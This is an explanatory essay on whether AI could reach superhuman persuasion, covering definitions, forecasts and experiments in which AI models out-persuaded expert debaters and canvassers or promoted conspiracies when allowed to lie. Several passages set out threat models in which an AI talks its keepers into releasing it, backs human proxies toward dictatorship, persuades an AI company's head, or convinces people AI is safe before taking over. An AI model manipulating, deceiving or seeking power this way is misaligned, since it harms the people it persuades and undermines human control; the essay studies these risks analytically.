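# Superhuman persuasion by AI: whether it is possible and whether human defences could keep up

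## What is superhuman persuasion, and why do some expect AI to reach it?

Superhuman persuasion, which some writers call "superpersuasion", is the ability to change people's beliefs or actions through communication more effectively than the best human persuaders can. People discuss it because artificial intelligence (AI) systems might acquire it, especially the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

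In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". On October 19, 2026 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, wrote on X that many people were going to "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", and that he might be one of them. "One-shotted" is video-game slang for killed with a single hit. EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) pointed out that Musk neither defined the word nor gave an example. The blogger Tadepalli, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), takes the two posts as evidence that the worry reaches the top of the industry.

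The two posts show only what their writers think, and they make different predictions. Altman expects AI to be able to persuade people before it can outthink them, while Musk imagines an AI that needs only one attempt to persuade someone. In a later live interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman described a less obvious danger that he thought about a lot, in which a model that the whole world talks to "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people "pretty hard to persuade", and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

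### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and trade

Suppose a landlord wants his tenant out by the end of the month. He shows her an advertisement for a flat that is cheaper than hers and closer to her work. She can check the rent, look at a map and make up her own mind. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on language models, calls this rational persuasion, meaning influence that works openly, through reason, evidence and sound argument.

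She stays, so the landlord, who knows she worries about her mother, phones late on Sunday evenings, when she is tired, and steers the talk towards how far away her mother lives. Everything he says is true, but this is manipulation because he is exploiting a worry and hoping she won't notice. Next he tells her, falsely, that the council is about to condemn the building. This is deception, which Jones and Bergen class as manipulation that works by creating a false belief. Then he threatens to cut off her heating, which is coercion. When she still won't go, he offers her two months' rent to leave, which is a trade.

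The threat and the offer change her actual situation by making it worse to stay or better to go. For that, he needs control of the boiler or money in the bank more than he needs skill with words. The advertisement, the phone calls and the lie he tried earlier changed only her view of her situation.

Writers on superhuman persuasion often don't distinguish persuasion from threats and payments, though the distinction affects how likely superhuman persuasion looks. The LessWrong post *my brush with superhuman persuasion* concludes that blackmail and bribery are the most effective forms of persuasion, and that AI will "trivially" become far better at persuasion than any human because it can find out everyone's secrets and desires. That may well be true if threats and payments count. But the claim is then a prediction about how much leverage AI systems will have, and experiments on conversation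 provide little evidence about that.

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that people are easiest to persuade when the action is in their interest, because true evidence is then enough to convince them. An AI could be extraordinarily good at finding actions that benefit both the person being persuaded and whoever deploys the AI, much as a landlord might find his tenant a flat she really does prefer. Binder treats this as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could become, and he expects that bound to be well above human level for sufficiently intelligent models. Such persuasion resembles trade in that both sides gain, but it still counts as persuasion when the benefit already existed and the persuader only pointed it out.

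Writers also differ on what counts as persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits the word to giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation separately. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, also includes deception, capturing attention, building relationships and even inventing new religions. Jones and Bergen's definition falls between these. It covers both honest argument and manipulation, so long as they work through the target's own thinking and the target could in principle resist. This definition fits the experimental evidence best, because a person or model told to change someone's mind usually mixes fair and unfair methods. The two can be hard to separate, as when a landlord mentions the cheaper rent but not the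 damp, and Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a clear line between them.

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, use a definition of AI persuasion that covers any case where an AI changes what its users believe, whether or not anyone meant it to. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job in 2022 was to check the company's conversational model LaMDA for discriminatory language. He became convinced that it was sentient, a belief that nobody at Google had wanted to produce. Only a definition that doesn't require intent covers the accidental influence that Altman worries about.

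### How researchers measure persuasion

The standard experiment works like a drug trial. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a large one, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. Participants first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 on three questions, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control group. Participants with a persuader had a text conversation, typically lasting six exchanges and 14 minutes, and were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards everyone rated the proposal again.

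The group that has the neutral chat is an active control, meaning that it has the same kind of conversation but on an unrelated topic. Comparing the two groups removes any change caused by spending a quarter of an hour with a chatbot or by answering the same question twice. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them at the end must come from the persuasion or from chance. The attitude shift is that difference, in percentage points.

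An invented example with eight people shows the arithmetic.

| Group | Ratings before | Average before | Ratings after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 20, 35, 45, 60 | 40 | 40, 40, 60, 68 | 52 |
| Active control | 25, 30, 45, 60 | 40 | 24, 34, 47, 63 | 42 |

The first group's average rating rose by 12 points, but the control group's rose by 2 without anyone trying to persuade it, so the attitude shift is 52 − 42 = 10 points. Eight people are far too few to rule out luck, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations. Real groups also never start with exactly the same average rating. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each person's final rating from their first rating, the issue, the number of conversations they had already had, and their group. The model also allows for differences between individual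 persuaders and targets. The attitude shift is the part of the prediction that depends on the group. Ordinary members of the public whom the researchers paid to argue by text achieved a shift of 4.7 points.

A shift of 10 points does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. In the example, the four targets moved by 20, 5, 15 and 8 points, but only the one who started at 45 crossed the midpoint. The same result can also give different impressions when reported as a relative gain or as a gain in points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that instructing models to supply facts and evidence raised the attitude shift from 8.34 to 10.60 points, which is a gain of 27%, or about 2.3 points.

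The method also misses changes in attitude, as Carl Hovland and colleagues defined the term in 1953. They distinguished attitudes, people's inclination to approach or avoid something, from opinions, the answers people usually give to a question. In Hovland's terms, the "attitude shift" in these experiments is a change of opinion. Burtell and Woodside, who draw on this distinction, think the most dangerous effects of persuasion come through attitudes, because attitudes are closer to what people do.

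### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early and influential version of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI far more intelligent than humans and ahead of them at nearly everything, and he listed "social manipulation" among six "superpowers" it might have. Such an AI could recruit human supporters or talk its keepers into letting it out of confinement.

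In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, described persuasion tools that needed no superintelligence: programs that analyse which messages work, chatbots that millions of people talk to, and AI coaches that advise a human persuader during a conversation. He thought such tools might become powerful before general AI arrived, though he expected countermeasures to improve as well. Jones and Bergen credit him with the point that persuasion offers quick and plentiful feedback to learn from.

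In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Barnes (2021) tried to make the prediction testable. In her test, people are told that they are about to talk to an AI avatar, that it can fake images and video, and that it may be lying to them. They then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI meets her standard for "highly competent persuasion" if about half of them end up trusting it over other sources of information for the next few days. She gave a 15% chance that this would become technically possible, with something like $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave 30% to each of two milder cases, a companion with the influence of an opinionated partner and an assistant that people trust over their friends. She called the numbers "very made-up", but although she took the danger seriously, she thought its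 strongest form would probably not come that early.

In 2023 Burtell and Woodside expected the power of persuasive AI to go to those with money, personal data and AI expertise. They also warned that widespread use of highly persuasive systems could contribute to "a loss of human control of our own future". Altman's post followed that autumn.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, these writings yield one argument:

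1. **A better persuader is possible.** The best human persuaders are not at the limit of what communication can do.
2. **AI will become one.** Developers will build systems that pass the best humans, on purpose or by accident.
3. **It will do so early.** AI will reach this level before it surpasses people at general reasoning and planning.
4. **Defences will lag.** People's habits, technical tools, rules and institutions will not adapt in time.
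5. **The result matters.** The gap between persuasion and defence will be large enough to change who holds power, or whether people stay in control of AI.

Barnes supports the first premise by considering how persuasive the most charismatic humans could be with plenty of time and plenty of information about their target. She thinks they could be very persuasive, and that this is only a lower bound on what is possible. But she also gives a reason for doubt, which is that our ancestors had much to lose from being easy to manipulate, so evolution has probably left few easy ways to do it.

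The case for the second premise rests largely on training. Developers can reward a model directly for changing minds, and Jones and Bergen compare this with the programs that learned to play Go better than the people who made them. The comparison is imperfect because success in persuasion is harder to measure than a win at Go. A persuader can easily learn what a target says straight after a conversation, but it is hard to find out what the target believes and does a month later. Barnes raised this problem herself.

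She argues that superhuman persuasion could come early because a persuasive conversation takes minutes or hours, so a model can become good at it without being able to plan over months. Practice is also affordable, since $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute conversations with volunteers paid $20 an hour. If persuasion came late instead, she thinks it would matter much less as a separate problem, because an AI capable of superhuman strategy would be the larger problem and manipulation would be just one of its tools.

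The fourth premise is that human defences will not keep up with AI persuasion, and facts about the persuaders alone cannot establish this. Musk assumed it when he counted himself among the likely victims.

Hackenburg and colleagues argued in 2026 that contests that now depend on human motivation and skill, such as election campaigns, lobbying and fundraising, could come to depend on access to the best AI. Tadepalli suggests that an AI unable to act in the world by itself could convince people to act for it. Jones and Bergen note that the effects could cancel out if both sides of a dispute use the same tools.

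The whole argument is less likely to hold than any one of its premises. Someone who gives each of the five premises a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 17%. But there is reason to worry even if the argument fails. An AI could decide an election without being a superhuman persuader in the strict sense, if it argued only as well as a competent canvasser but cost almost nothing to run and could talk to every voter in the country.

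## How precise are the claims, and how much persuasion would be enough?

Hackenburg (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, concluded that the leading AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. Three writers described these experiments in 2026, each with a different label. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, reported them under the headline "Superpersuasion". Tadepalli called the models superhuman "on paper". Linch weighed the experiments against how little AI persuasion has visibly achieved elsewhere, and placed AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional. The three largely agree about what happened in the experiments but differ over what a persuader has to do to count as superhuman.

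### Two scales of persuasive power

A post on an online forum sorts persuaders by what they can get people to do, while Linch sorts them by which people they can match at persuasion. The table pairs the post's levels with the nearest of Linch's four tiers, though the pairing is approximate.

| Level on the forum scale | What the persuader can do | Nearest tier in Linch |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Convince people of some things, but less well than a friend or a fairly good salesman | Below the lowest tier |
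| Ordinary human | Match a friend who really wants something, or the best salesman at the local car dealership | Median human to median professional |
| Charismatic leader | Give people entirely new goals, such as devoting their lives to a cause | Peak human |
| Personalised charismatic leader | Do the same to many people at once, choosing what works best on each | Genuinely superhuman |
| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | Genuinely superhuman |
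| Arbitrary control | Make people do anything their bodies are capable of | Genuinely superhuman |

According to the forum post that sets out the scale, anything above the personalised charismatic leader would be surprising. Even an AI at that level would have the pull of a charismatic leader over huge numbers of people at once, and the post's examples of such leaders are Steve Jobs, Rasputin and Hitler. The post doubts the hypnotic level because human hypnotists need a willing subject. Arbitrary control would mean that some burst of noise could make a listener's arm move an inch to the left. The economist Bryan Caplan was denying this sort of power when he said that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself.

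Linch's tiers compare an AI with people in their own fields. The human peak is Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion, or Donald Trump on television. The top tier covers any AI that is meaningfully better than such people in several important ways, and it has no upper limit. An AI somewhat better than Kissinger at diplomacy and Clinton at face-to-face discussion would therefore share a tier with one that could control people like puppets.

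The forum scale has a different weakness. It measures skill and reach together, so a charismatic leader can move up a level largely by using the same methods on more people, without getting much better at persuading any one of them.

### What a testable claim has to fix

To check the claim that AI persuades better than humans, we need to know which humans. Hackenburg used professional canvassers and expert debaters, who are much harder to beat than ordinary volunteers. A forum writer who ran an informal persuasion experiment in 2025 had complained about earlier claims, saying that calling AI superhuman because it beat average participants was like calling a chess program superhuman because it beat people picked at random. But even expert debaters are probably less persuasive than the people in Linch's peak tier.

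Anyone making the claim also has to specify what the persuader asks for and what the target would give up by agreeing. People give up nothing when they change a rating on a scale from 0 to 100. In one of Hackenburg's experiments the persuaders asked for real donations to the charity Save the Children, but Linch points out that the sums were fractions of a pound. A persuader who can get a stranger to donate 20 pence may be unable to get a tenant to give up her flat.

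Time and channel also matter. Hackenburg's attitude experiments allowed 8 to 15 minutes of text in a single session. Clark notes that humans can match AI when researchers artificially constrain it, such as by limiting the length of its messages. Whether AI beats expert debaters therefore depends partly on whether it is allowed to write more than they do.

The target's state of mind also varies. Hackenburg's participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI, whereas Barnes's proposed test includes a warning that the AI may be lying. Tadepalli says that study volunteers give their attention by definition, and suspects that people willing to take part don't hold their views very strongly. The forum writer instead proposed a crude definition of superhuman persuasion as getting people to do something they have deliberately decided not to do.

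You can't tell from an average how many people changed their minds. Suppose 100 people talk to an AI and their average rating rises by 5 points. All 100 could have moved by 5 points, or ten could have moved by 50 while the other 90 stayed where they were. Small shifts by everyone might tip a close referendum, while large shifts by ten people look more like cult recruitment and are closer to what Musk's "one-shotted" suggests.

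A claim about persuasion also needs to include how long the effect lasts, and how long is enough depends on the persuader's purpose. A fraudster needs the effect to last only until the bank transfer goes through, but someone building a movement needs it to last for years.

### Altman's prediction in three versions

In October 2023, Altman said he expected superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence, but he specified none of these details. He also didn't say how long "well before" is or what counts as general intelligence. In all the versions below, "well before" means at least a year, the margin Barnes used in her forecast, and AI reaches the "general mark" when it outperforms human experts at every kind of work people do at a computer, excluding persuasion.

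1. In the weak version, AI produces a larger attitude shift than professional canvassers and expert debaters do, in a text conversation of up to 15 minutes with volunteers who don't know whether they are talking to a machine. This version is wrong if AI reaches the general mark while the professionals still match it.
2. In the middle version, AI gets more people to make a real sacrifice than the best human specialists can. The request might be to give a month's wages to charity. The targets know that they are dealing with an AI, both sides have a week, and a gift counts only if the donor still stands by it three months later. This version is wrong if AI reaches the general mark and the best fundraisers still do as well in such a trial.
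3. In the strong version, AI can get most people to do something they have firmly decided against, using words alone. Researchers could give each participant a sealed envelope and promise £1,000 to anyone who talks to the AI for a day and keeps the envelope closed. This version is wrong if AI reaches the general mark and most of the envelopes are still closed.

Each version also fails if the persuasion comes first but by less than a year.

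Hackenburg's result meets the persuasion half of the weak version. It has little bearing on the middle version and almost none on the strong one.

Even in these forms, the prediction is hard to disprove. It concerns the order of two events, so no failure to persuade can refute it until AI reaches the threshold for general intelligence. The word "capable" makes it even harder to test, because a failed trial may show only that nobody tried hard enough. Barnes addressed this by specifying a budget of about $100 million, and a fair test of the middle or strong version would also need to specify a budget.

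### The charge of shifting ground

People on both sides accuse each other of a "motte-and-bailey", which means defending a modest claim when challenged and then returning to a bolder one. Here the modest claim is that AI persuades better than the best humans, and the bolder one is that it can make anyone do anything.

Clark's headline shows how easily a reader can mistake one claim for the other. The text below it describes an advantage in typed conversations about policy and charity, but a reader who knows "superpersuasion" from stories about an AI that talks its way out of confinement may come away believing a much larger claim.

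Sceptics can make the same move in reverse, by treating an objection to the strongest claim as an objection to weaker ones. Caplan's ten words are a fair objection to arbitrary control, but not to the claim that an AI could recruit for a cause as well as the best recruiters who ever lived. One believer in superhuman persuasion complained on a forum of having seen this mistake a few times, from people who assumed that the term had to mean persuading anyone of anything.

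This criticism is a good reason to distrust the word "superhuman", but a weaker reason to dismiss the worry about AI persuasion, because a modest advantage in persuasion might be enough to justify it. Anyone who thinks so has to explain how a modest advantage could lead to real power without anything like hypnosis.

### From a small advantage to power

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, describes such a route. It grew out of a debate in which the writer's opponent compared power to an efficient market. The opponent's view was that people notice new tricks and push back, unlike a computer, which can be hacked suddenly.

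The writer answers that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over states anyway, with merely human abilities, and that 20th-century dictators had enough power to make their subjects build whatever weapons and industry the regime wanted. An AI seeking such power could look for ambitious people to act as its proxies and help them rise. It wouldn't have to choose correctly the first time, because it could back many people at once and shift its support to those who made progress.

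One objection is that dictators succeed through luck. Lenin, for example, failed for years until a war gave him his chance. The post argues that an AI can also wait for years and can help bring about a crisis. It adds that conscious, ruthless political ambition is rare in the population but common among dictators, which suggests that they succeeded at something they were trying to do.

That last step is weaker than it seems. Suppose a country contains 5,000 people with a dictator's ambition and one of them succeeds. Each had only a 1 in 5,000 chance, even though every dictator in this example is ambitious. The benefit of backing many proxies depends on that chance. If 100 proxies each have a 1% chance, independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each has a 1 in 5,000 chance, it is about 2%. So the AI would have to improve its proxies'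 odds a great deal. Their chances also wouldn't be independent, since a competent police force could stop them all, and every extra proxy is one more person who might reveal the plan.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects an AI to find willing helpers easily. It points to people with "AI psychosis", who have acted out of character to support a chatbot's cause, sometimes wrecking their own lives. The writer accepts that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects smarter models to win over others too.

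An AI could also take a shorter route and persuade the head of an AI company. Persuading that one person could give it influence over the code that the company's models write for everyone else, and over conversations with close to a billion users. The writer thinks such people would be easier to persuade than most, because they already expect AI to turn out well and are biased towards what they helped to build.

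One reader of the post imagined a more modest scenario, in which a likeable but not especially intelligent AI brings together a few talented people who would not otherwise have trusted each other. But the reader also pointed out that the people who now fall in love with chatbots are mostly not the young engineers and security experts such a group would need.

Much of the post's argument rests on abilities other than persuasion. Its AI is a superintelligence, which could plan over many years and might keep control of a dictator who no longer needed its help. The argument therefore fits a world in which superhuman persuasion arrives late, and gives much less support to Altman's prediction that it will come before general intelligence. Another reader asked what an AI that still needed humans to run civilisation would do with its power. The reply was that it would convince everyone that AI was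 safe, speed up the building of robots that could replace humans, and then take over.

### Quantity and ownership

*Sophistry on Steroids?*, by the philosopher McKenna, argues that AI persuasion could be dangerous even if AI is no more skilled at it than humans, because of how much of it there could be and who would own it. McKenna judged from the studies then available that AI was about as persuasive as humans, and doubts that it will ever be far better, because people are naturally wary of attempts to influence them.

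Most public questions have good arguments on several sides, and no one can think of them all alone. People depend on the media, universities, think tanks and each other to supply them. McKenna calls this supply the "marketplace of arguments" and hopes it will offer a representative sample. Producing arguments and getting them noticed takes people time and effort, which limits how much of the market any one side can fill. AI largely removes this limit, but only a few companies have the money, skill and equipment to build and run the leading models. Those companies could come to decide which arguments most people hear.

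McKenna considers the case most favourable to the companies, in which their models offer genuine reasons for conclusions that the companies themselves believe. Even then, a small group controls the balance of public argument. This power goes to the AI's owners, rather than to the AI itself as in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*.

An AI can persuade a smaller share of people than a human canvasser does and still change more minds, because it can talk to far more people. In a hypothetical example, a canvasser who talks to 200 people and persuades 1 in 20 changes 10 minds. An AI that persuades only 1 in 50 but talks to ten million people changes 200,000.

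However, the example assumes that ten million people will listen. Publishing a thousand more articles doesn't give anyone more time to read, and Tadepalli observes that canvassers have to keep the door from closing before they can persuade anyone. Quantity is likely to matter most where a company controls both what it writes and what people see, as when people ask its chatbot questions.

Owning a model may also matter less than McKenna supposes. A campaign that wants to flood a debate with arguments can rent a model instead of building one. Jones and Bergen pointed out that if its opponents do the same, the effects may partly cancel out. The model's owner would then have power mainly through the limits it sets on what the model will argue.

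Binder offers a historical case in which ordinary persuasion did lead to great power. When Lyndon Johnson became leader of the Democrats in the US Senate, the job carried almost no formal authority, and the previous two leaders had lost their seats. Johnson found out what each senator wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as things to trade. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they took his deals because they benefited, and then had reason to keep him happy.

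Binder thinks an AI could do this on a far larger scale. A small advantage might grow, since each deal would bring influence and information that helped with the next. People might see the danger and still accept a deal, because anyone who refused would lose its whole benefit and do almost nothing to stop others from accepting.

### Should bribery and blackmail count?

Johnson also traded in campaign money, and it isn't obvious that a persuader who pays people is still persuading them. A 2025 experiment by the forum writer who made the chess comparison is relevant here. It was meant to provide a human benchmark for comparison with AI, and the writer was its only subject. The writer opened a question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and invited users to persuade the writer to settle it as "yes". The writer promised to try very hard to settle it as "no", and would have put the odds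 of doing so at about 80%.

Users threatened to leave bad ratings, and one threatened to cut off his own toes. Others offered cat pictures. Bribes in Manifold's own currency had little effect because the writer already had plenty of it. About $4,000 in donations to charity and a month of messages from one especially persistent user eventually persuaded the writer to settle the question as "yes". That user also came to meet the writer in person and had a side bet with his son on the outcome.

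One reader took this to show that blackmail and bribery are the most effective forms of persuasion, and so that AI is bound to become far better at persuasion than any human. Another objected that $4,000 had simply bought the result. The writer concluded instead that persuasion provokes resistance, because when one side pushed harder for "yes", the other pushed harder for "no". The writer also found that bribes worked far better when combined with other methods, and thought a test of AI persuasion would mean little if the result depended mainly on how much money the AI could spend on bribes.

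Some of the dispute is about what counts as persuasion. Another forum user had been thinking only of talking, and spent a year and a half convinced that superhuman persuasion made no sense. Then a friend explained that blackmail, bribery, deception and even drugs were supposed to count. McKenna's definition excludes coercion and manipulation, which rules out blackmail.

A test could separate persuasive skill from spending power by giving the human and the AI the same budget. If an AI with $4,000 succeeds where people with $4,000 fail, it is the better persuader, and part of its skill may be finding out that the target cares about charity and not about cat pictures. The forum writer suggested a similar test, and would count it as some evidence of superhuman persuasion if an AI got the same result with $30 of computing and a small gift in the post. In blackmail, finding the secret is investigation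 or hacking, and only making the threat believable is persuasion.

Bribes and threats could help an AI take power, whether or not we call them persuasion. An AI with plenty of money and access to people's secrets could be dangerous even if its writing were no more persuasive than an ordinary person's. But that danger isn't evidence that an AI could take power with words alone.

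## Does AI already out-persuade skilled humans?

AI already out-persuades skilled humans, at least in typed conversations with strangers. The best evidence comes from four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI changed people's minds more than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did. The persuaders could not bribe or threaten people, so the results depend on what they wrote and how fast they wrote it.

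The researchers ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They preregistered each one, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting any data, which makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the most striking. In September 2026 they followed up with the participants to measure how much of the effect remained, and they added the results to the November version of their paper.

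### The persuaders

The first experiment compared AI with three groups of humans. The "random laypeople" came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The "selected laypeople" had won a four-round online persuasion tournament, in which the only feedback they received was whether they had reached the next round. The "elite debaters" came from world championship debating. Each debater had about five practice conversations, an hour and a half in total, to get used to the chat software and to how Prolific participants respond.

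For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and received a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with the AI and read its instructions. They could also reread their earlier conversations, see how much they had persuaded each target, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Few persuaders get feedback this good. A canvasser, for example, learns whether someone signed up, but not how much they persuaded that person or which reply would have worked better.

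The third experiment brought in 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. They earned £140 an hour, compared with about £12 for the targets, and received the list of issues a week in advance. The expert groups' advantages included choosing which issues to argue, researching them beforehand and competing for £1,000 bonuses.

The AI persuaders were six commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. In the first three experiments, they all had the same basic instruction, to persuade by providing information. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had found this the most effective strategy for changing attitudes.

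Humans and AI argued for the same ten policy proposals, each of which stated its main drawback. One was that Britain should keep the monarchy even though it costs taxpayers money and leaves the head of state unelected. Another was that Britain should raise the state pension age even if more people in demanding jobs have to work into their late 60s.

### The size of the lead

| Persuader | Attitude shift, in points |
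|---|---|
| AI | 13.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Random laypeople | 4.7 |

The tournament winners and the uncoached debaters came between the random laypeople and the coached debaters. AI moved people about three times as far as an ordinary person, and about 40% further than the strongest human group. The canvassers were tested in a separate experiment, where AI did slightly worse than its overall average and beat them by 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5), a lead very unlikely to be due to chance. The two versions of Claude were the most persuasive models, as Clark noted.

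The professional canvassers did worse than the debaters, but their score may understate how persuasive they are in their usual work. Canvassers usually work in person and repeat the same appeal, whereas here they had to type arguments about museum collections and the pension age.

The researchers checked several more mundane explanations for AI's lead. About 5% of targets left after being matched with a persuader and before giving a final rating, and in the first two experiments fewer of them left the AI group than the human groups. The comparison would be unfair if targets who disliked being argued with were more likely to leave one group than the other. The researchers therefore recalculated the lead under the assumption about who had left that was least favourable to AI, and AI stayed ahead. The human persuaders did not get worse over successive conversations, which rules out tiredness.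 Targets assigned to a human often had to wait longer for a partner, but the wait made no difference to AI's lead.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effects of individual human persuaders, and none of the 318 estimates was above the AI average. The individual estimates matter because a group average could hide a few exceptional persuaders.

This is strong evidence that people as persuasive as AI were rare in these groups, but weaker evidence that there were none. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group, which would be only about 23 for each coached debater. If individual targets' shifts typically differ from the average by 20 points, an average over 23 conversations could easily be wrong by 4 points, which is as much as AI's whole lead over the coached debaters. Luck should also have lifted some people's estimates above the AI average, unless the statistical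 model pulled extreme estimates towards the group's average, as models of this type generally do. The researchers could therefore have missed a debater or two who really matched AI.

### Holding AI to human speed

In the first experiment, the debaters' messages averaged about 51 words and took about 92 seconds each. A language model can write several times as much in a few seconds. To find out how much this difference mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a condition to the second experiment that limited the AI to the debaters' pace.

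It was easy to delay the messages, but harder to control their length, because models that are told to write about 51 words often write noticeably more or fewer. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target length every day, chosen so that its average over the whole experiment would match the debaters':

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and ℓ is the length to ask for next. If the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 61 over the first 40% of conversations, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 61) / 0.6, or about 44 words. Keeping to that target for the remaining 60% would bring the model's final average to 51.

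In this experiment, AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points at its normal speed and length, and by 0.0 points at human speed and length.

So the models were about as good as coached world championship debaters at making a short argument, and won because they could fit more of the argument into the same conversation. Matching those debaters is impressive, but it is far from knowing some secret combination of words.

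The AI's lead still counts if it comes from writing faster, since anyone who uses AI to persuade people will let it write as fast as it can. A fairer criticism is that the experiment slowed the humans down. The software disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, and it stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A fundraiser who works by text message can normally paste in a paragraph that a colleague has already written and tested.

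Typing is also a slow way for humans to communicate. The debaters' 51 words in 92 seconds come to about 33 words a minute, while people often talk at around 150. In a spoken conversation, both sides would be limited by how fast the listener can follow, and nobody could follow an AI that talked five times as fast as a human. If AI's lead comes mostly from throughput, it should therefore shrink when both sides speak. The four experiments did not test this prediction, because they all used text, and speech differs from text in more than speed. For instance, a voice can build trust, and either AI or humans might be better at that.

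### Facts, and whether they were true

AI used the extra words mostly to make more factual claims. The researchers used software to pick out every fact-checkable claim in the persuaders' messages. AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed.

When AI had to slow down, the targets' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. They also found the slower AI more human-like, but that evidently didn't make up for the missing information.

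Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation, also predicted which groups were most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that average claim density, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average attitude shift across the human groups and AI conditions. The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone and among the AI conditions alone. Once the researchers took claim density into account, it made no clear difference whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

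On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the number of claims adds the same number of points. Going from 12 claims to 37 was associated with about 4 extra points, or roughly 2.5 points per doubling. If the same pattern continued, AI would need almost 150 claims to gain another 5 points, and nobody can weigh 150 claims in a quarter of an hour. Adding more facts alone therefore seems unlikely to make AI far more persuasive.

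All this is a correlation, so the facts themselves may not be what persuaded people. The researchers randomly assigned targets to persuaders, but they didn't randomly assign the number of claims. Persuaders who know a subject well can state more facts, and they can probably also choose better arguments and answer objections better. A curious target may ask more questions, and so receive more facts, and may also be readier to change their mind. The speed limit reduced the number of claims, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a 51-word message also has less room for explanations, examples and direct replies to what the target has just said.

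The 89% figure is also for group averages. Anything else that increased from laypeople to debaters to AI would fit those averages about as well, and the number of claims in a single conversation would predict the target's shift much less accurately. The group's 2025 study offers some causal support because the researchers randomly varied whether models were told to supply facts, but that instruction can also change a model's writing in other ways.

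The researchers used software that searched the web to check each claim. On average, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The people they tried to persuade could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

The psychologist Tom Stafford (2026), in his newsletter *Reasonable People*, nevertheless saw good news in the June version of the study. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), he argued that an AI that persuades by producing more facts is not sinister. If persuasion requires evidence, what people can be persuaded of depends on what someone can reasonably claim about the world.

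His argument works only if false evidence is less persuasive than true evidence, and another set of experiments gives reason to doubt that. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI argued either for or against the theory and was allowed to lie. It moved people substantially in both directions, and truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than those who heard the case against it did.

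But Costello and colleagues also found some support for a weaker version of Stafford's view. When they told the AI to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Arguments against the theories also produced more very large changes in belief than arguments in favour, and a later correction could undo the effect of the arguments in favour. So the facts do seem to limit a persuader who has to be honest, but they limit a dishonest one much less, at least over a single conversation in which the target checks nothing.

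### Asking for money

In the fourth experiment the researchers measured donations instead of ratings. They worked with AppcoUK, a canvassing firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers took part, again for £140 an hour, and raised money for the cause they knew best.

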